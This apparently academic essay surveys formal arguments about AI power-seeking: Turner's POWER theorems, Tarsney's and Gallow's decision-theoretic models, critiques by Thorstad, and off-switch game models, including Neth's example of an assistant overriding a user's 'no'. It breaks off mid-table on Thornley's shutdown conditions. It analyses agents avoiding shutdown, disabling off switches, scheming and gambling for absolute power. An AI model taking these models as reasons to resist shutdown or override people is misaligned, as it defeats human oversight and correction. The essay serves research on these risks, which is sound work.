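The definition subtracts R(s), the reward of the starting state, because the agent receives that reward whatever it does. The factor in front only changes the scale. A reward of 1 at every later step adds up to γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 when γ = 0.9, and multiplying by the factor turns this back into 1. POWER is therefore the average reward per step that an optimal agent could obtain from the next step onwards, with earlier steps weighted more heavily.

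Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A robot that is off receives the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average, so its POWER is 1/2. A robot in the hall can choose the best of three states. The largest of three such numbers is 3/4 on average, so its POWER is 3/4.

This measure assumes that the agent knows the best policy. By the same standard, anyone who fills in a lottery ticket has the power to win, because some choice of numbers will win. Turner and colleagues discuss this problem and define a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows about, so that an agent gains power by learning.

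### What "most reward functions" means

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward only being off, the off state has the most POWER. Turner and colleagues avoid this choice by comparing each reward function with its relabellings, which assign the same numbers to different states.

Suppose a reward function gives 10 to off, 6 to the hall, 3 to the kitchen and 0 to the workshop. There are 24 ways to assign these four numbers to the four states (we can ignore the entrance, because the robot collects its reward whatever it does). If the robot is very patient (γ is close to 1), only the state where it ends up matters. Switching off is then best in the 6 assignments that give 10 to off, and entering the hall is best in the other 18.

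In this technical sense, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, for every reward function, at least as many of its relabellings satisfy the claim as satisfy its opposite. The definition allows a tie, so "most" can mean exactly half.

The main step of the proof takes any relabelling that makes switching off strictly best and swaps the rewards of off and the hall. Entering the hall is then strictly best, because the robot can stay there and collect the reward that off used to have. Different relabellings remain different after the swap, so each one that favours switching off has its own counterpart that favours entering the hall.

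Turner and colleagues prove two general theorems in this way, and both hold for every discount factor:

- States with more options have more power. If everything an agent could do from state A has a relabelled counterpart among the things it could do from state B, then B has at least as much POWER as A for most reward functions.
- Preserving options tends to be optimal. If two actions lead to separate parts of the environment, and one part contains a relabelled copy of the other, then for most reward functions it is at least as likely to be optimal to enter the part that contains the copy.

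The discount factor, γ, still affects how strong the tendency is. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the probability that the robot does best by switching off is 1/2 − γ/4. This is 50 per cent for a robot that considers only the next step (γ = 0), falls to 27.5 per cent at γ = 0.9, and approaches 25 per cent as γ approaches 1.

Many environments lack the exact copies that these theorems need. Turner and colleagues therefore add a result for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future, so only where they end up matters. Such agents tend not to end up in any one particular state. For example, a robot tends not to stay for ever at the exact centre of a room, although it may pass through. It cannot leave shutdown, however, so if it does better elsewhere, it has to avoid shutdown entirely. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over"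 state, while staying alive keeps thousands of other endings available.

The theorems do not imply that an optimal agent always goes where it has the most power. Turner and colleagues construct an environment in which going north leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and going north-east leads to one with POWER 2/3, yet going north-east is optimal twice as often. Every long-run outcome available from the north-eastern state is also available from the northern one, but for most reward functions going north is a detour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), repeats the example to warn against thinking that the theorems are true by definition.

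The theorems can also be read as reassuring. Turner and colleagues note that an optimal agent in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. The same mathematics can therefore suggest both that an agent would resist human control, including shutdown, and that it would be cautious about irreversible damage.

### How the count depends on the list of states

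The robot's odds of one in four depend on the modeller's list of states. The table shows how the odds change when the same choice is described with a different list, still with a very patient robot and independent random rewards between 0 and 1.

| How the modeller describes the endings | How often switching off is best |
|---|---|
| One off state; hall, kitchen and workshop | 1 in 4 |
| One off state; one state called "still running" | 1 in 2 |
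| Nine harmless final states, from which the robot chooses; hall, kitchen and workshop | 9 in 12 |
| Nine off states, from which chance picks one; hall, kitchen and workshop | 5 in 36 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the robot or chance selects among the nine states. If the robot chooses, it gets the best of nine rewards. If the state is selected by chance, switching off is worth the average of the nine, which is rarely higher than the best of three. The result therefore depends on how many endings the agent can choose between, rather than on the total number of endings.

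This partly answers the charge that the count is arbitrary. After a real shutdown the world continues in countless ways, but the machine chooses none of them, so a modeller has a good reason to count shutdown as one option. The modeller has no equally good reason to count the alternatives as three. If the model divided the building into a thousand rooms, the chance of switching off would fall to about one in a thousand, and with a single room it would be one half. When rooms are merged into one state, no reward function can assign them different rewards, so the list of states is an assumption about which differences a goal can depend on.

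### The premise that the risk argument needs

People have used these theorems as evidence about real AI. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found little empirical evidence of power-seeking but wrote that conceptual arguments and "formal proofs" justify a stronger expectation that it will arise in some systems. Overall, she judged the evidence for existential risk from misaligned power-seeking "concerning but inconclusive".

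The philosopher David Thorstad disputes this use of the proofs in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. (An earlier working paper, *What power seeking theorems do not show*, raised five challenges to several such theorems.) He separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together:

- Goal Realization: certain things, such as power, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
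- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity, and this would be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He still would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most people who want some money or influence do not want to rule the world. The risk argument depends on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and Thorstad argues that the theorems do not establish it.

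His first objection is that Turner and colleagues' results support a premise other than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The results show that agents tend to avoid shutdown, which is naturally used to answer someone who says that people could simply switch off an AI system that was trying to disempower humanity. But that answer assumes the system is trying to disempower humanity, which is what Catastrophic Goal Pursuit was supposed to establish.

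Turner and colleagues conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They do not prove this, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers others. A modeller could add a state that stands for human extinction, as Kovarik and colleagues require, but in the theorems it would be just another label, because the count is the same whether the robot's extra options are rooms or disasters.

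Thorstad considers two ways to support the conjecture. One is to argue that an agent needs resources to keep its options open, and needs to stop people from using those resources against it. He replies, following the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that disempowering people may itself close off options, for instance by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. And even an agent that wants to keep its options open may not want this strongly enough to cause a catastrophe.

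The other way is to say that POWER is already the dangerous kind of power. Thorstad answers that POWER measures only how well placed an agent is to achieve its goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save whales also does better if it has more of it. (Tarsney has since proposed more general definitions of power, which the next section covers.)

If the theorems concern shutdown, a defender's best reply is to use them only to support the argument's fourth premise, that restrictions on a powerful agent fail by default. An off switch is one of the main restrictions people rely on, and the theorems show that an agent could have a reason to defeat it without having any instinct for survival. They do not establish whether the agent could do so. Turner and colleagues write that average-optimal agents would generally prevent deactivation "if physically possible".

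### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection is that designers could remove the threat. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent there can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem about preserving options then implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal. The third row of the table is a small version with nine states.

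This leaves a defender of the theorems with an awkward choice. If they accept that real agents would enter Dreamland, then designers could make AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. If they say instead that a sophisticated agent would see that one way of counting sheep is much like another, they concede that the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and so they can't conclude much from shutdown being a single state.

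A defender could respond by restricting the range of goals. An agent that wants to make steel gives every state in Dreamland the same reward, because none of them contains steel. The nine dream states then count as one option, and in the robot example the odds return to one in four if the remaining rewards are still random. This restriction is reasonable for systems that companies build to do a job in the outside world. However, it is an assumption about what agents want, and much of the theorems' appeal was that they seemed to need no such assumption.

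Another reply is that Dreamland is isolated only by assumption. In Thorstad's model, nothing outside can affect an agent that has entered, but a real machine that counted sheep would run on electricity. People could cut off the supply, so the machine might have a reason to stop them. I think this is the stronger reply, but it defends the informal argument and not the theorem, since it relies on a need for resources that the theorem does not mention.

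### Relabelled goals and actual agents

The third objection is that facts about relabelled goals are little help in predicting how any particular agent will behave. Thorstad imagines a choice between helping an old woman across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values gives a person who prefers robbery, so half of the relabellings favour crime. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, three-quarters of the relabellings favour crime. This does not show that Thorstad narrowly avoided becoming a criminal, or that a longer list of possible crimes makes him more dangerous, because his upbringing did not pick his values by shuffling them.

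Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this. They note that their definition of "most" counts every relabelling equally, although people may be more likely to specify some than others. They write that, without further information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour seeking power under the conditions of their theorems. But we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

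That last remark is close to the extinction argument's first premise, but the theorems do not prove it. They count every relabelling equally, which makes them a poor guide to design errors, because a designer who gets a goal slightly wrong is unlikely to swap the values of two unrelated outcomes. A more relevant count would include only the goals that training could plausibly produce. Krakovna and Kramar moved towards such a count with a theorem about trained agents, which comes up again with the models of the off switch.

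Thorstad's alternative is also unproven. He expects a superintelligent system to be capable of enough moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. A critic can reply that knowing what people value is different from acting on it. Whether training reliably produces both is an empirical question that can't be answered with a formal model that leaves out training.

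### Decision-makers that are not optimal

One objection to the theorems is that they assume optimal behaviour, and real AI systems rarely behave optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces this assumption with retargetability, which means roughly that someone can redirect a decision-making process from one set of outcomes to another by changing its settings, such as a reward function.

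Their first example is a version of Pac-Man with three endings: a ghost kills the player, the player eats a cherry, or the player eats an apple. If the endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. Two of them make death the best ending, and four favour a fruit. The same kind of count works for processes that do not maximise anything:

- A process that picks one of the three endings at random survives two-thirds of the time.
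- A process that takes a number from 1 to 6, and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1, survives for five of its six settings.
- A process that always goes to the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem does not apply to it.

The general theorem also gives a minimum ratio. Suppose that every setting that favours outcomes in set A can be rearranged in n ways to favour outcomes in set B instead, and that all the rearranged settings are different. Then at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A. This answers a question Turner and colleagues had left open about whether more symmetries in an environment guarantee a stronger tendency.

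Turner and Tadepalli then consider Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which a player explores a temple full of traps. An early learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of reward could redirect it to the rest of the temple. A better algorithm might learn to collect either a key in the first room or a sword further away. The trained agent would then stay in the first room if the key were worth more, and leave if the designer swapped the two values. They speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. On this view, the harmlessness of weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones, because weak systems cannot learn behaviour as complicated as resisting shutdown.

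The extension deals well with the complaint about optimality. It also counts the settings that developers choose instead of an agent's goals, which is closer to how people build AI. But developers don't choose settings at random, so Thorstad's third objection still applies. The example of random choice also shows that a process can "seek" survival in this sense without having any interest in it. A process that picks one of the three endings at random survives more often only because it is alive in two of them.

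The prediction can reverse depending on what one counts. Turner and Tadepalli describe a situation in Montezuma's Revenge in which the player dies unless the first move is down. There are five possible first moves, so a process that is retargetable over first moves tends to choose one of the other four and die. A process that is retargetable over long-term outcomes tends to move down and live. They consider retargetability over moves less worrying but also less useful in practice, which is a reason to expect developers to aim for control over outcomes.

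They also list cases in which their results should not cause concern. One is an AI system whose goals match human interests. For example, people would want a map-drawing robot to prevent its own deactivation. Another is a system that is not retargetable. They state that their results do not prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world.

### Turner's later view

Turner has since rejected the use of these theorems as evidence of risk. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he describes both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and says that he misdirected thousands of hours into proving such theorems. He has not withdrawn the mathematics, but he says he had accepted a mistaken picture of reinforcement learning, the method of training a system with rewards. In that picture, training produces an agent that tries to maximise its reward, so the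 optimal policy for a reward function indicates what a highly capable system would do. Turner now says that in modern methods, reward mainly controls how strongly each piece of experience changes the network. The trained system may have quite different goals, or none that resemble a reward function. The 2022 paper had already made this point in a footnote.

The essay mainly criticises a related argument about scheming, in which an AI system hides its real aims from its developers to gain power later. The argument is that many more goals are compatible with scheming than with honest behaviour, so training will probably produce a schemer. Turner quotes a reply by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who point out that the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot learn arithmetic.

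Suppose a network is trained to add numbers of up to four digits, using a sample of the 100 million possible pairs. A rule could assign any of 19,999 sums to each pair, so the rules that fit the sample but give wrong answers elsewhere vastly outnumber the rule for addition. If training picked at random among the rules that fit, the network would almost certainly fail on new problems. In practice, networks do learn to add, because training strongly favours some rules over others. A probability estimated by counting rules can be wrong by an enormous factor if it ignores this preference.

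One can try to repair the argument by counting settings of the network's weights instead of rules, since many settings can implement the same rule. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that his arguments had always been about something like this count. Turner agrees that a repaired argument would need it, but he thinks nobody understands the space of weights well enough to do it. Anyone who wants to turn the power-seeking theorems into a forecast faces the same difficulty.

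Turner limits his criticism to systems that developers train mostly to predict text and then adjust lightly with human feedback. He explicitly excludes systems that they deliberately train to be autonomous agents. He still worries that people will build such agents and give them large-scale projects, and that competition will push companies to automate economic decisions. A reader asked him about training a capable system for a very long time on the outcomes of its actions, until it learned to pursue goals in many circumstances. Turner answered that this could be a very bad idea, because training for agency may well produce it, but he did not find it obvious that the result would be catastrophic by default.

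## A more general definition of power and what it predicts

The theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to agents that collect a reward in each state and discount later rewards. An earlier theorem by Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumes a world of separate regions, with fixed rules for how resources spent in one step yield more in the next. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) argues that results with such special assumptions give only limited support to a claim about a wide range of goals and situations. He tries to prove that power is useful without assuming any particular rewards or environment.

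### Trees, lotteries and random goals

Tarsney works with decision trees. The agent chooses the branch at some points in a tree, and chance determines it with known probabilities at others. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its choices, which may include choosing at random. Each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The set of lotteries that an agent can reach from a position therefore describes everything it can bring about from there.

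For example, suppose that a town will build a library on one of three sites (north, south or west), and an agent may have some influence on the decision. It could be in one of these positions:

- **Spectator:** each site has a 1/3 chance, whatever the agent does.
- **Northern lobbyist:** the agent can leave the chances alone or raise north to 2/3, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.
- **Free lobbyist:** the agent can raise any one site to 2/3 in the same way.

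The agent assigns each outcome a value between 0 and 1 and maximises expected utility, so it judges a position by the best lottery available there. Tarsney regards this as an assumption about rationality that leaves open what the agent's goals are. He doubts the common argument that any sufficiently optimised system must behave this way.

The agent's goal is random, in a sense meant to express ignorance of what it wants. The probability distribution over goals must meet three conditions:

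- **Symmetric:** any assignment of values to outcomes is as likely as the same values in a different order.
- **Regular:** every region in the space of possible goals has some probability, however small.
- **Almost surely non-uniform:** the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally is zero.

Many distributions meet these conditions. The values of different outcomes may be correlated, and most of them may be high or low.

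A ranking of positions is a convergent instrumental goal if it predicts what agents with random goals choose. Given two positions, convergence is weak if such an agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked one as the lower, strict if it is more likely to, and absolute if it does so with probability 1. Each claim must hold for every distribution of goals that meets the conditions. An indifferent agent picks at random.

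### Four ways to have more power

Tarsney defines having more power as being able to bring about a wider range of lotteries. He makes "wider" precise in four ways. The last column of the table gives the chance that an agent picks the more powerful position in versions of the library example, if its values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | Convergence | Chance of choosing it |
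|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and at least one more | Strict | 75% |
| Interiority | Every lottery the other offers, with room to spare in every direction | Absolute | 100% |
| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Weak | 50% |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Strict | 60% |

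The northern lobbyist has more power than the spectator by inclusion. No agent does worse as the lobbyist, because the lobbyist can leave the chances alone. To prove strict convergence, Tarsney must also show that the extra lottery is better for some goals. The lotteries available in a finite tree form a convex shape, one without dents, so for any lottery outside the shape there is a goal that ranks it above everything inside. Slightly different goals give the same ranking, and regularity guarantees that together these goals have a probability above zero. In the example, half of all agents value north above the average of the other two sites and prefer to be the lobbyist. The rest are indifferent and toss a coin, so 75 per cent of agents choose to be the lobbyist.

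Interiority implies that the free lobbyist has more power than the spectator. The lobbyist can improve on the spectator's lottery by moving some probability from a site it likes less to one it likes more, unless it values all sites equally, which has probability zero.

Permuted inclusion ignores which outcomes an agent can influence. By symmetry, a random agent is equally likely to prefer a set of lotteries or a relabelled copy of it, and adding further lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. That proves weak convergence, but Tarsney shows with a three-outcome example that strict convergence fails. In library terms, one position fixes the chances at 1/2 for north, 1/3 for south and 1/6 for west. The other offers a choice between two lotteries:

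- 1/3 for north, 1/2 for south and 1/6 for west
- 1/6 for north, 2/3 for south and 1/6 for west

If we swap the labels "north" and "south", the first position's only lottery becomes one of the second position's two, so the second position has more power. But an agent that values north above south takes the first position, and one that values south above north takes the second. The extra lottery doesn't lead more agents to choose the second position, because it is useful only to agents that would have chosen that position anyway.

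Permuted interiority avoids this. Suppose the second position instead starts from the first lottery on the list and lets the agent move up to five percentage points from any site to any other. Some agents with a mild preference for north now choose the second position because they value this freedom more than the better odds for north, which breaks the tie.

These relations cover several means that people have suggested are convergent. A destroyed agent can reach only one lottery, and a surviving agent can reach roughly the same lottery by doing nothing, so survival gives more power by inclusion. Free information never reduces an agent's power, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney is more cautious about money and energy, since the claim that they help with any end is an idealisation.

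### The charge of triviality

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) warns that defining "power" as the ability to pursue one's ends effectively and without cost makes power useful by definition. Free birthday candles are also useful, but nobody concludes from this that a superintelligent system will probably use them.

Tarsney accepts that his first two results are elementary, but replies that they also imply something about the sacrifices and risks an agent will accept. Suppose the spectator can try to become the free lobbyist, but with probability p the attempt fails and the town builds on the agent's least favourite site. If the agent values the sites at 1, 1/2 and 0, its expected value is 1/2 as a spectator and 3/4 as a lobbyist. It therefore makes the attempt whenever (1 − p) × 3/4 > 1/2, that is, when p is below 1/3. This threshold rises to 1/2 if the agent values one site at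 1 and the others at 0, and falls to 1/5 if it values two sites at 1 and one at 0.

The reply answers the charge of emptiness. Most goals would not justify taking any risk to get candles, whereas interiority guarantees that almost every agent will accept some risk to get power. But it doesn't determine how much risk, which we would need to know to predict dangerous behaviour.

Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to an agent from what it would pursue, since the drawbacks of pursuing something may outweigh its usefulness. Even having more options has drawbacks, since choosing takes longer and the extra options may cause resentment. If the outcomes include such drawbacks, the position with more options no longer offers everything that the other one does, so inclusion doesn't apply. Tarsney concedes that most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind, so inclusion and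 interiority will rarely if ever rank an agent's actual options. He still thinks the results are useful as approximations, like theorems about infinitely repeated games.

### Options that power cannot rank

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking, meaning one that compares every pair of positions, can be a convergent instrumental goal. This includes any ranking that gives each position a score. One natural score he considers takes the highest probability that the agent can give each set of outcomes and averages these probabilities over all the sets.

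His proof compares two kinds of influence, which with three outcomes look like this:

- **Veto:** the agent rules out one site, and the other two have a 1/2 chance each.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one site to 3/5, and the other two have a 1/5 chance each.

An agent that would be happy with two of the sites (values 1, 1 and 0) prefers the veto, which is worth 1 to it, to the boost, which is worth 4/5. An agent that wants only one site (values 1, 0 and 0) prefers the boost, which is worth 3/5 to it, to the veto, which is worth 1/2. Tarsney calls the first agent "easy to please" and the second "hard to please". The first mainly wants protection against the worst outcome, while the second wants a better chance of the best one.

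A distribution over goals could make nearly all random agents easy to please, or nearly all of them hard to please. Both kinds of distribution are symmetric, and both become regular if one gives every other goal a tiny probability. So any ranking of the two positions, including a tie, makes a wrong prediction under some permitted distribution. Tarsney's candidate score favours the veto, by about 0.69 to 0.65, which would be the wrong prediction for an agent that is hard to please.

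The question has a definite answer once someone specifies the distribution. If the three values are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent prefers the veto when its second choice lies more than a third of the way from its worst site to its best. This happens two-thirds of the time.

A theorem with fewer assumptions applies more widely but is less informative about any particular choice, which is one form of Levins's trade-off. Tarsney assumes almost nothing about where goals come from, but in the case of the veto and the boost, the answer depends on their origin. Making a prediction therefore requires adding an assumption back. Thorstad makes a similar point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, suggesting that the missing assumptions concern a system's architecture, its capacity to learn and its training environment.

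### Absolute power

An agent's behaviour is easier to predict when it has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is worth more to any expected-utility maximiser, whether it is easy or hard to please. Suppose an agent's present prospects are worth v, on a scale from 0 for its worst outcome to 1 for its best. If it can gamble on gaining absolute power, with a probability p of getting its worst outcome instead, it gambles whenever p < 1 − v. A spectator with values 1, 1/2 and 0 would accept any risk below one half, while an agent whose prospects are already worth 0.99 would refuse any risk above 1 per cent.

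Real agents will probably never have absolute power, but the value of a position changes continuously with the lotteries it offers, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. How useful the theorems are for predicting behaviour therefore depends on how capable AI systems become. They are most informative about a system that could realistically come to dominate the world and has poor prospects otherwise. If future AI systems have many rivals, and seeking power is dangerous and rarely succeeds, Tarsney expects the theorems to be relatively uninformative about their behaviour.

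An agent can have absolute power in this sense without reducing anyone else's power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each of them has absolute power over the pizza. When agents want different things and refuse to defer, power must be at least partly competitive. But the argument for extinction also needs to establish when an agent would have reason to disempower others, which Tarsney leaves to later work.

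Tarsney also leaves open how real goals compare with random ones. An agent might simply dislike seeking power, and then convergence could not be absolute. He suggests that someone who doesn't know an agent's preferences should consider this dislike no more likely than an attraction to power, so strict convergence might still hold. But developers who deliberately train a system to dislike seeking power do know something about its preferences.

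### Gallow's random desires

Gallow uses the same theory of rational choice and reaches more sceptical conclusions. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, who assigns a number to each possible world, meaning a complete history of everything. The numbers are random and independent, with the same average for every world, and each is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it.

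A complete history includes what Sia did, so two different acts can never lead to the same world. Gallow calls these "grand world" decisions and considers them the right model of reality. For example, if Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, she may prefer not to interrupt her work to dismantle humanity for its atoms, and a model should allow for that. Modeling decisions this way greatly changes the results, because neither of two acts can lead to the other's outcomes, so inclusion and interiority can never hold between them. Sia would probably still rather be a free lobbyist than a spectator, but this would no longer be certain.

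For single decisions, Gallow proves that Sia is as likely to prefer act A to act B as the reverse. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent, symmetric random numbers, so it is as likely to be positive as negative. He does find three biases:

- **Leaving less to chance.** Suppose one act leads to a known world, and two others each lead to a coin toss between two worlds. If the values follow a bell curve, Sia picks the predictable act about 37 per cent of the time and each of the others about 32 per cent. Averages tend to be middling, so an uncertain act is less often the best (and less often the worst).
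- **Having more choices later.** If Sia can take today's prize or wait for one of four others, she takes today's only when it is the best of the five, which has a probability of 1 in 5.
- **Keeping her desires.** Suppose Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, or adopt new desires that will make her choose the first. Keeping them gives her the better of two random values instead of one, so she keeps them two-thirds of the time.

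Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) dispute even the third bias, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

The second bias resembles a preference for power, but Gallow shows that it can work against survival. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette. If she survives the round, she faces the same choice again. Most of her possible plans begin with roulette, so if her desires are random, she will probably play. The two models also differ on other supposed convergent means.

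| Means | Tarsney | Gallow |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Usually gives more power | Depends on the decision |
| Information and better thinking | Never reduces power if it is free | Perhaps less likely, since its results are hard to predict |
| Resources | Some support, with idealisation | No general bias |
| Keeping one's goals | Assumed from the start | A bias in many decisions |

Gallow adds that a bias may be small. For example, a person asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is unlikely to say either. Gallow concludes that his results at best weakly support Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence.

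In an online discussion of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, Jeremy Gillen objected that comparing two complete plans is different from comparing first moves. Any two plans may be equally likely to be the better one, even if nearly all of the best plans begin in the same way. In the game with five prizes, for example, taking today's prize is as likely to be the best plan as waiting for any particular other prize, yet Sia usually waits. Gillen proposed a test in which an agent has a million steps to adjust the numbers that describe its world. Each step changes one number by 0.01, or by 0.1 if the agent has spent a step on better technology. He expected most random goals to favour getting the technology early. Gallow replied that the large number of such plans counts in their favour but their lower predictability counts against them, and that he did not know which effect would be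 stronger.

Gillen answered that one can remove both effects by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same. The answer then depends on the independence assumption. If every history has its own independent value, improving technology is no more likely to be the best first move than any other, because it leads to the same number of histories. But if similar histories have similar values, the technology usually helps, because reaching ten times as far lets the agent choose between substantially different outcomes. Other readers of the draft also found independence unrealistic. One argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that actual training produces.

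## Models of the off switch that reach opposite conclusions

Besides Turner and colleagues' theorems about avoiding shutdown, researchers have modelled the off switch in three other ways. All three models bear on the extinction argument's fourth premise, that restrictions on a powerful agent fail by default. In one, a capable agent lets people switch it off, while in the other two it usually does not. The critics accept the proofs but dispute the models' assumptions.

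### An agent that is unsure what people want

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a human and a robot. The robot's goal is to benefit the human, but it doesn't know how good or bad its planned action would be for her. It has three options:

- act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- defer, which means announcing the plan and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off

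Suppose the action is worth +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. Deferring to a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.6, because she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to such a human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Even a robot that is 99 per cent sure its plan is good does better by deferring, which is worth 0.99, than by acting, which is worth 0.98. The human's decision gives the robot information without lowering the payoff of any outcome, so it can only improve the robot's choice.

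The result holds only if the human's decision depends on how good the action is and the robot is uncertain about how good it is. If she pressed the switch at random half the time, deferring would be worth only 0.1, and the robot would have as much reason to disable the switch as to protect itself from any other random hazard. A robot that is sure its action is good gains nothing by deferring, and loses if there is any chance that she will stop it by mistake.

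Now suppose that the human is right with probability q, whether the action is good or bad. Deferring is then worth 0.6q − 0.4(1 − q) = q − 0.4, which exceeds 0.2 only if q is above 0.6. This threshold equals the robot's confidence that the action is good. Whenever the possible gain and loss are equal, a robot that favours acting will defer only if it considers the human's judgement more reliable than its own, so a robot that is 99 per cent sure will defer only to someone who is right more than 99 per cent of the time.

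That is sometimes how a robot should behave. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. But in the model, a robot also has less reason to defer as it becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

Designers can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a very uncertain robot is not much use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, usefulness fell more steeply as uncertainty grew when the robot had more actions to choose from. They also point out that in their game the robot can learn about the human's preferences only from her use of the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

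### How people make mistakes

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows that a small error rate can be enough to end deference. In the paper's example, Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking a hotel for Alice. He thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. This implies a 90 per cent chance that she wants the hotel, with an average value of 45, and a 10 per cent chance that she doesn't, with an average value of −5.

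Booking without asking is worth 40. If Alice's answer is wrong with probability ε, deferring is worth

0.9 × (1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1 × ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε

which falls below 40 once ε exceeds about 1.2 per cent. The answer could be wrong because Rob mishears Alice, or because she is lying or deceiving herself about what she wants.

Rob would still value Alice's opinion if he did not have to follow it. With an error rate of 2 per cent, there is a 16 per cent chance that Alice wants the hotel when she says no. She would gain far more from a good booking than she would lose from a bad one, so Rob's best choice is to book it anyway. Neth concludes that valuing information is different from deferring, and that the original argument linked the two too closely.

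The example depends on Alice being as likely to err about important matters as about trivial ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had assumed instead that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. In their version, the human allows an action of value U with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 1, she wrongly stops an action worth 1 about 27 per cent of the time, but wrongly stops an action worth 10 only once in about 22,000 times. If Alice were like this, she would give Rob a wrong answer about 1.4 per cent of the time overall, which is above the threshold of 1.2 per cent. Deferring would nevertheless be worth about 40.48, so Rob would still defer.

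It therefore matters when people make mistakes, as well as how often. We can reasonably expect people to make fewer mistakes when deciding whether to book a terrible hotel than a mediocre one. The same expectation is less reasonable for an AI system's plans to re-engineer the climate, because people may not understand a plan well enough to see what is at stake.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) turns the model into a game where the human sends a message about her preferences. Neither extension restores a general guarantee that the robot will defer to the human.

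Neth also doubts that every capable agent would value information. The theorem about free information assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain to update its beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to worst cases may prefer to avoid information because it might be misleading. Correct updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a real agent can at best approximate it. An agent that knows this can sometimes have good reason to turn down free information.

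Neth also questions one of the game's attractions, which was that designers would not need to specify human values correctly because the robot would ask. When the human is fallible, whether the robot asks depends on its initial beliefs about her preferences, and Neth expects those to be as hard to specify as a reward function. This brings back the extinction argument's first premise. The game also assumes that someone has already built a robot whose goal is to benefit the human, whatever that turns out to require, so it doesn't predict how agents with other goals would behave.

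### An agent that cares whether it continues

*The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers agents that may have any goals. In the basic situation, an agent can leave a shutdown button alone, try to prevent people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. These actions change only the probability of a press, not what would happen with or without one.

Thornley's first theorem has six conditions:

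| Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The agent's preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is available. |
| Backward Induction | The agent predicts what it would do at the next step and takes this into account now. |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | If two courses of events differ only in whether the agent tried to interfere with the button, it has no preference between them. |
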